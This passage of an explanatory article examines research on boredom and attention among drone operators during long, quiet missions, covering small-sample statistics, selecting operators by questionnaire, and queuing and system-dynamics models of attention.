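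To prevent boredom, 98 percent of the pilots chatted with colleagues, 85 percent read and about two-thirds did puzzles. Only 9 percent described themselves as very bored most of the time, and one person chose the most extreme answer.

### What nine or thirty people could detect

The table shows how much researchers can learn about a correlation from different numbers of people, using the usual significance threshold of 0.05. For each number, the third column gives the size of true correlation that they would detect four times out of five.

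| People | Smallest significant correlation | True correlation detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.67 | about 0.8 | 12% |
| 30 | 0.36 | about 0.5 | 37% |
| 85 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 80% |
| 273 | 0.12 | 0.17 | over 99% |

With nine students, Mkrtchyan and colleagues could reliably detect a correlation only if it was about 0.8 or stronger, which would mean that boredom proneness explained almost two-thirds of the differences in performance. Hardly any personality questionnaire predicts behavior that well. An experiment of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 seven times out of eight. Researchers would need about 240 people to detect a correlation as weak as the one among the airline pilots.

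Imprecise measurement makes the problem worse. A four-hour mission with six targets gives only a rough idea of how good an operator is, because luck affects when the vehicles find the targets. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the performance score has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.32.

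The choice of volunteers probably weakened the correlation further, because correlations shrink when participants resemble each other, and most of the students had low boredom proneness and very high performance scores. Easily bored people may also be less likely to sign up for two four-hour sessions of monitoring. The null results therefore rule out a very strong relationship among people like these, but are compatible with a moderate one or none.

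### Conscientiousness and agreeableness

MIT News reported that conscientiousness was common among the top performers in a four-hour drone experiment, but didn't report how common it was among the other volunteers. If most of the volunteers were conscientious, the top performers would be too, whether or not the trait helped.

In the experiment with alerts, Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested whether five personality traits were correlated with performance in sessions with and without alerts. Conscientiousness was marginally correlated with performance in the sessions without alerts, but not in those with them. With nine people, a correlation has to be about 0.6 to come that close to significance, and the true value could then be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. If "marginal" means a p-value below 0.1, ten such tests would produce about one marginal result by chance.

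The correlation appeared only without alerts. This may be due to chance. Alerts may instead help less conscientious people to keep up, but they had no significant effect on attention, so there is little reason to prefer this explanation.

The students' average conscientiousness was slightly, but not significantly, below that of the US population. They still paid close attention and performed very well, so doing well on this mission doesn't require unusual conscientiousness. The prize, their interest in the task or their ability may have been enough.

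The results from busier simulations are mixed. According to Kelley and colleagues, Lin (2017) found that more conscientious and more agreeable people did better on demanding drone tasks and relied less on the automation. Agreeableness was also among the better predictors of performance in the missile experiment. But neither trait predicted performance in the much larger two-hour experiment with 131 students.

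### Sleep

Mkrtchyan and colleagues asked the students how long they had slept on each of the previous two nights, but reported no analysis of the answers. Nine people would again have been too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship. But each student came on two different days, so the researchers could have compared each student's results after longer and shorter nights of sleep. This would have removed the effect of lasting differences between people, which make small studies imprecise.

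Kelley and colleagues tried to keep sleep from affecting their results. Soldiers had to sleep at least six hours the night before, avoid caffeine for 16 hours before each session and have no history of medical conditions that affect sleep. Their accuracy on the slower task still fell within half an hour, so accuracy can fall this way even without a short night. Because of the sleep requirement, the experiment can't show how much worse tired operators would have done.

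Real crews are often more tired than the participants in laboratory studies, as the sleep problems among Predator crews show. A tired operator may look bored on video and may report on a questionnaire that time passed slowly. Studies of working crews would need to measure both sleep and boredom proneness to tell whether the trait predicts anything that tiredness doesn't.

The distinction matters in practice because an air force can change a shift schedule for everyone, while selecting operators by a trait only changes who does the job.

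### Choosing operators by questionnaire

Suppose an air force used the Boredom Proneness Scale to select drone operators, and scores predicted poor monitoring as well as they predicted complacency among the airline pilots. If the worst 25 of 100 applicants counted as poor monitors, rejecting the 25 most boredom-prone applicants would turn away about 8 poor monitors and 17 people who would have done better. Rejecting 25 applicants at random would turn away about 6 poor monitors.

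| | Poor monitors | Others | Share who are poor monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 applicants | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 25 rejected | 8 | 17 | 32% |
| 75 accepted | 17 | 58 | 23% |

Applicants selected with a boredom proneness questionnaire would be only slightly better than the applicants as a whole. Screening might be worthwhile if there were many more good applicants than jobs, since the questionnaire costs almost nothing. But a questionnaire score would be a poor reason to reject someone who had done well in training.

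The true benefit would probably be even smaller, because applicants can easily tell which answers an employer wants. Someone who hopes to become a drone operator is unlikely to admit that time always drags, whereas the volunteers and pilots in these studies had no such reason to hide their boredom.

Newer questionnaires may be more useful. Martarelli and Jost describe one from 2021 that covers how people deal with boredom, for example by trying to be productive or by doing things generally known to be bad. This is closer to what an air force needs to know, which is whether a bored operator will check the map or go to sleep. But applicants could fake these answers just as easily, and researchers would first have to show that the questionnaire predicts behavior on a real or simulated watch.

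Selecting for conscientiousness has a different drawback. Cummings told MIT News that conscientious people may be good at watching a nuclear reactor but may hesitate to fire a weapon, which she called a possible "Catch-22". The concern is reasonable, but the MIT drone missions couldn't test it because operators approved attacks by clicking a button to destroy a symbol. Hesitation may also be desirable if it gives an operator time to notice a mistake.

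Another approach is to give applicants a long, quiet simulated mission and see how they do. This measures the behavior directly and is harder to fake than a questionnaire. But the students in the alert experiment watched less in their second session, so a single trial could make applicants look more attentive than they would be at work. The mission would also need more events than Hart's, or luck would largely decide who passed.

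The review *Boredom in the Workplace* lists personnel selection among the uses of boredom research and recommends more naturalistic experiments that resemble boring jobs. For selection, such experiments would also need far more people than the MIT studies had. Ideally, they would be real applicants who take the questionnaire before training and then have their monitoring measured over many shifts. Gaming experience would need the same kind of test, since Hart's link between it and worse results was based on ten gamers.

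## Computer models of attention during long, quiet missions

Comparing designs through four-hour experiments is slow. Hart tested 39 people to get complete data on 30, and raters then had to code 120 hours of behavior. To compare five alert schedules at three replan intervals, with 30 new people for each combination, researchers would need 450 volunteers and 1,800 hours of monitoring. A computer simulation of an operator could run the same comparison in minutes, so researchers would need to test only the most promising designs on people.

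Two researchers at MIT simulated operators' attention during long, quiet missions. Mkrtchyan's 2011 model represents an operator who switches attention in cycles. Gao's 2016 doctoral dissertation, *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, treats attention as a level that rises and falls during a session. Both models reproduced some results of the experiments. But Gao's model failed to predict attention in the alert experiment, even though that mission was almost the same as Hart's, so it is not yet reliable enough to screen new designs.

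### Mkrtchyan's switching model

Mkrtchyan's model is a discrete event simulation based on queuing theory, the mathematics of waiting in line. Tasks such as identifying a target or reviewing a schedule are like customers, and the operator is like a clerk who serves them one at a time. The simulation jumps from one event to the next, for example from the arrival of a task to the moment the operator finishes it. To run such a simulation, a researcher has to specify how often tasks arrive, how long they take and which the operator handles first when several are waiting.

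In a busy mission, tasks wait mostly because the operator is doing something else in the interface, which rarely happens in a quiet one. Hart's volunteers worked in the interface for 11.4 percent of the session, and each action took about four seconds. If tasks arrived at random and always took four seconds, a new one would wait about a quarter of a second on average for the operator to finish earlier ones. If the operator were busy 70 percent of the time, the average wait would be nearly five seconds. A realistic model of a quiet mission therefore has to include the time operators spend looking away.

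A queuing model can represent distraction by making the operator unavailable for a while. The average delay these absences cause is the sum of their squared lengths divided by twice the length of the session. The lengths are squared because a longer absence is more likely to coincide with an event and also delays the response for longer.

| Absences in a four-hour session | Total time away | Average delay |
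|---|---|---|
| 96 of 1 minute | 96 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 66 of 1 minute and 1 of 30 minutes | 96 minutes | 2 minutes |

A single half-hour absence makes the average delay ten times as long, although the total time away is the same. A modeler therefore needs to know how long each absence lasts, but Hart's thesis mainly reports the total share of time spent in each attention state.

According to Mkrtchyan, the model predicted operators' workload accurately and their performance "reasonably well" in four-hour missions. The workload result is less impressive if the model's inputs came from the same experiment. Utilization is roughly the number of tasks an operator does multiplied by the average time each one takes, so a model given both figures from an experiment will reproduce that experiment's utilization almost automatically. Predicting how much extra work operators will give themselves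 is much harder, and such work accounted for 23 of the 27 minutes they spent working in Hart's experiment.

Mkrtchyan notes that the model was less accurate because it left out operator error. In a basic queuing model, a task is complete once the operator has spent enough time on it. But Hart's volunteers placed only 73 percent of the requested searches correctly, and an operator who quickly mislabeled a hostile target could leave it undestroyed. A model that omits errors will tend to overestimate performance, especially for weaker operators. The alert experiment was a lenient test of this limitation because most participants scored very highly.

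This kind of model also can't show that Hart's runner-up did well because of switching. It calculates delays from the length of absences, so a simulated operator who returns every minute will always respond quickly.

### Gao's model of attention and control

Gao began with the Boredom Influence Diagram, which shows how the influences on an operator with little to do affect one another and the outcomes, but not by how much or how fast. Gao therefore used it as the basis for a mathematical model, the Performance and Attention with Low-task-loading (PAL) model, which calculates how task load, attention and performance change over a session.

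PAL is a system dynamics model, a type engineers and economists use to track quantities that build up and drain away, like water in a bathtub. The water level is a stock, and the water running in from the tap and out through the drain are flows. One important stock in PAL is executive control, the mental capacity to keep attention on a task when something else is more appealing. Paying attention to a dull mission drains it, and it recovers when the operator eases off.

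Attention and control form a balancing loop. More attention drains control faster. As control runs low, attention drifts, which slows the drain and lets control recover. Attention should therefore fall steeply at first and then level off above zero. The idea resembles the compromise between the underload and resource accounts of vigilance.

Gao's model also has a loop for self-imposed work. An attentive operator with nothing to do looks for work, such as adding a search or rearranging the schedule. If the extra work holds the operator's attention, the loop reinforces itself. When attention drifts, the operator does less extra work and has even less reason to look at the screen.

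### One quiet hour, step by step

Three simplified equations can show how these loops interact. They use invented numbers and are not Gao's own formulas. *A* is the share of attention on the mission, *C* is the store of executive control (1 when full), *R* is the share of time spent on required work, and *W* is the share of time spent on all work. Each step lasts 15 minutes.

| Quantity | Equation | In words |
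|---|---|---|
| Work | W = R + 0.3 × (A − R) | Operators turn 30 percent of their spare attention into extra work |
| Control | new C = C + 0.2 × (1 − C) − 0.3 × A | A fifth of the missing control returns, and attention drains some away |
| Attention | new A = 0.5 × new C + 0.5 × W | Control and work both hold attention |

Suppose the operator starts with full control and 60 percent attention, and required work takes 2 percent of the time, as in Hart's mission. Total work is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.58, or about 19 percent. Over the next 15 minutes, control falls by 0.3 × 0.6, from 1 to 0.82. No control is restored in this step because it started full. Attention is then half of 0.82 plus half of 0.19, or about 51 percent. Repeating the calculation gives the values for the rest of the hour.

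| Minutes | Control | Attention | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 15 | 82% | 51% | 17% |
| 30 | 70% | 44% | 14% |
| 45 | 63% | 39% | 13% |
| 60 | 59% | 36% | 12% |

Attention falls by nine percentage points in the first 15 minutes but by only three in the last 15. It eventually settles at 32 percent, where control recovers as fast as it is depleted, and total work settles at 11 percent.

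The simplified model's attention averages 45, 34, 32 and 32 percent in the four successive hours, close to the directed attention in Hart's experiment, which was roughly 46, 34, 27 and 29 percent. But this match is poor evidence that executive control works as the model assumes, because a model with five invented numbers can easily be made to roughly match four observed ones.

The rule that turns 30 percent of spare attention into extra work gives the right total for Hart's volunteers, who averaged 34 percent directed attention and 11.4 percent utilization, but not for the students in the alert experiment. The students averaged 64 percent directed attention, so the rule predicts a utilization of about 21 percent, but their actual utilization was 14.6 percent. Spare attention therefore does not turn into extra work at a fixed rate.

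### What the fit to Hart's experiment means

Gao measured how well PAL matched the data with R², which compares the model's errors with those of a much cruder prediction, the average of the data. The formula is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average every time. For Hart's experiment, PAL had an R² of 0.63 for attention and 0.98 for targets found.

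Gao's 0.63 is a reasonable fit, since attention on video is noisy and depends on events such as arguments in the room. The model captured much of the decline, but the fit doesn't show that a draining store of control caused it, because other explanations predict a similar curve. Even a rule with no psychology in it can fit well. Setting attention at 46 percent in the first hour and 30 percent afterward gives an R² of 0.88 for Hart's four hourly averages. (Averaging over an hour removes much of the noise, so this is not directly comparable with the 0.63.) A more informative test would compare PAL with simple rules like this one on the same data, to see whether the executive control store improves the prediction.

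The 0.98 for targets found is weaker evidence, even though it looks much more impressive. A running total can only rise, and Hart's software released one target an hour, so almost any model that finds most of the targets will produce a total that rises at about the right pace. The invented example below compares an average number of targets found with a model in which operators find 0.9 targets every hour.

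| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found during the hour | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −3 |
| Running total | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | |
| Model | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 0.98 |

The model does not include attention, yet its R² is 0.98 for the running total of targets found (including the zero at the start). It predicts the number found in each hour less accurately than guessing the average would. Predicting how long each target goes unfound, or which operators find targets late, would be a better test of whether attention affects the search.

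### Why the model failed on the alert experiment

When Gao applied PAL to the alert experiment of Mkrtchyan and colleagues, R² for attention was negative. R² calculated with this formula is not a squared number, and it falls below zero when a model's errors are larger than those from always predicting the average. PAL therefore predicted the students' attention less accurately than a constant equal to their average would have.

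A model can have a negative R² even if it predicts the right kind of decline. Suppose the students' directed attention was 70, 64, 62 and 60 percent in successive hours. These figures are invented, but they average 64 percent, like the real ones. The simplified model, with numbers chosen to suit Hart's volunteers, predicts 45, 34, 32 and 32 percent, which gives an R² of about −56. Adding 28 points to every prediction raises R² to about 0.7, because the curve had the right shape but was too low.

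A negative R² is also likely when attention hardly changes, because there is very little variation to explain and a model that is only a few points off can do worse than a flat line. The students were much more attentive than Hart's volunteers, so either problem could have affected PAL. If PAL predicted the wrong level of attention, it needs better information about the people and their incentives, but if it predicted the wrong shape of the decline, its account of how attention declines may need to change.

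In either case, the failure is serious for a model meant to help designers. The two experiments used the same simulation and session length and required almost the same amount of work, yet a designer who used Hart's data to predict students' behavior in the new mission would have greatly overestimated their distraction. Differences in participants, prizes and coding rules probably affected the results more than anything a designer would change in the interface.

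### The reactor and missile data

Gao also compared PAL with the two emergency experiments and describes PAL as a general theory that could explain behavior in different kinds of supervisory control. For the reactor experiment, Gao concludes that people performed worse when their attention was lower. This is plausible, but the data are a poor test of it. In PAL, attention falls during the watch and lower attention worsens performance, so later alarms should lead to more failures. PAL would therefore match the reactor results even if the four-hour time limit had caused all the extra failures after later alarms.

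Gao used the missile experiment, in which everyone had the same 100 seconds, to test whether lower attention does more harm when the task is hard, and reports that the model's results supported this. An operator tracking three threats may have time to recover from a slow start, while one tracking six does not. But the groups were small, and the worst results on the hard task came in the middle of the session. The model's store of control drains and then levels off, which cannot explain why people would do better later on, so the model would need another factor, such as a growing expectation of an emergency.

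### Simulated alerts and extra tasks

Gao also used PAL to try out ways of helping operators. In these simulations, alerts made little difference, while additional engaging tasks helped.

The result for alerts agrees with the experiments, in which chimes had no significant effect. But it was not a prediction made in advance, because Mkrtchyan had already reported the results for the first nine students in 2011. One would also expect roughly this result from the structure of such a model. In the simplified version, an alert that raises attention by 20 points leads to 6 points of extra work, which holds attention up, but it also drains 6 points of control. These effects cancel out, so the alert brings the operator back to the screen only temporarily, and 15 minutes later attention is exactly where it would have been without the alert.

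A model that tracks only average attention can't show whether alerts would help by breaking up long absences. A model that represents individual events, such as Mkrtchyan's, is better suited to testing this.

The prediction about engaging tasks is more useful because the long drone experiments had not already settled it, but it too depends on an assumption. Suppose designers increase required work from 2 to 10 percent of the session. In the simplified model, working drains control as fast as watching does, so attention eventually settles less than two points higher, rising from about 32 to 33 percent. If only watching without working drains control, the same change raises attention by about five points, from 38 to 43 percent. Designers would need to know which assumption is closer to the truth before deciding whether extra tasks are worth adding.

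The experiments give little help with this, although the loss of engagement in the two-hour experiment suggests that frequent tasks don't keep people engaged if they find the work tedious. The prediction therefore depends most on whether the task is engaging, which is also the hardest part to quantify before testing the task on people.

Short extra tasks would delay responses only slightly. An operator who spent 10 percent of the session on 20-second tasks would respond to an unexpected event about a second later on average, assuming they finished each task before responding. If the tasks prevented even one half-hour absence, the benefit would far outweigh this delay.

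### Depleted control or a lesson learned?

Researchers measured falling attention in the four-hour missions, but nobody measured the draining of executive control. The model uses a store of executive control to explain the fall in attention, so that fall isn't independent evidence that the store exists. The loop from spare attention to extra work has somewhat better support because Hart recorded both and they were correlated, but the correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

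In the alert experiment, the students' directed attention fell from about 70 percent in the first session to 58 percent when they came back on another day. This suggests that depletion was not the whole explanation, because a store of control that refills with rest should have been full again, and they should have watched about as much as before. The drop fits the explanation several students gave, that they had learned how little watching the mission needed.

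The students may also have relaxed, and a night's rest would not undo that either. A model that included what operators learn about the mission could predict lower attention from the start of a second session. It would also suggest a risk that working crews watch less even when well rested, because they may have learned from hundreds of quiet shifts that nothing will happen.
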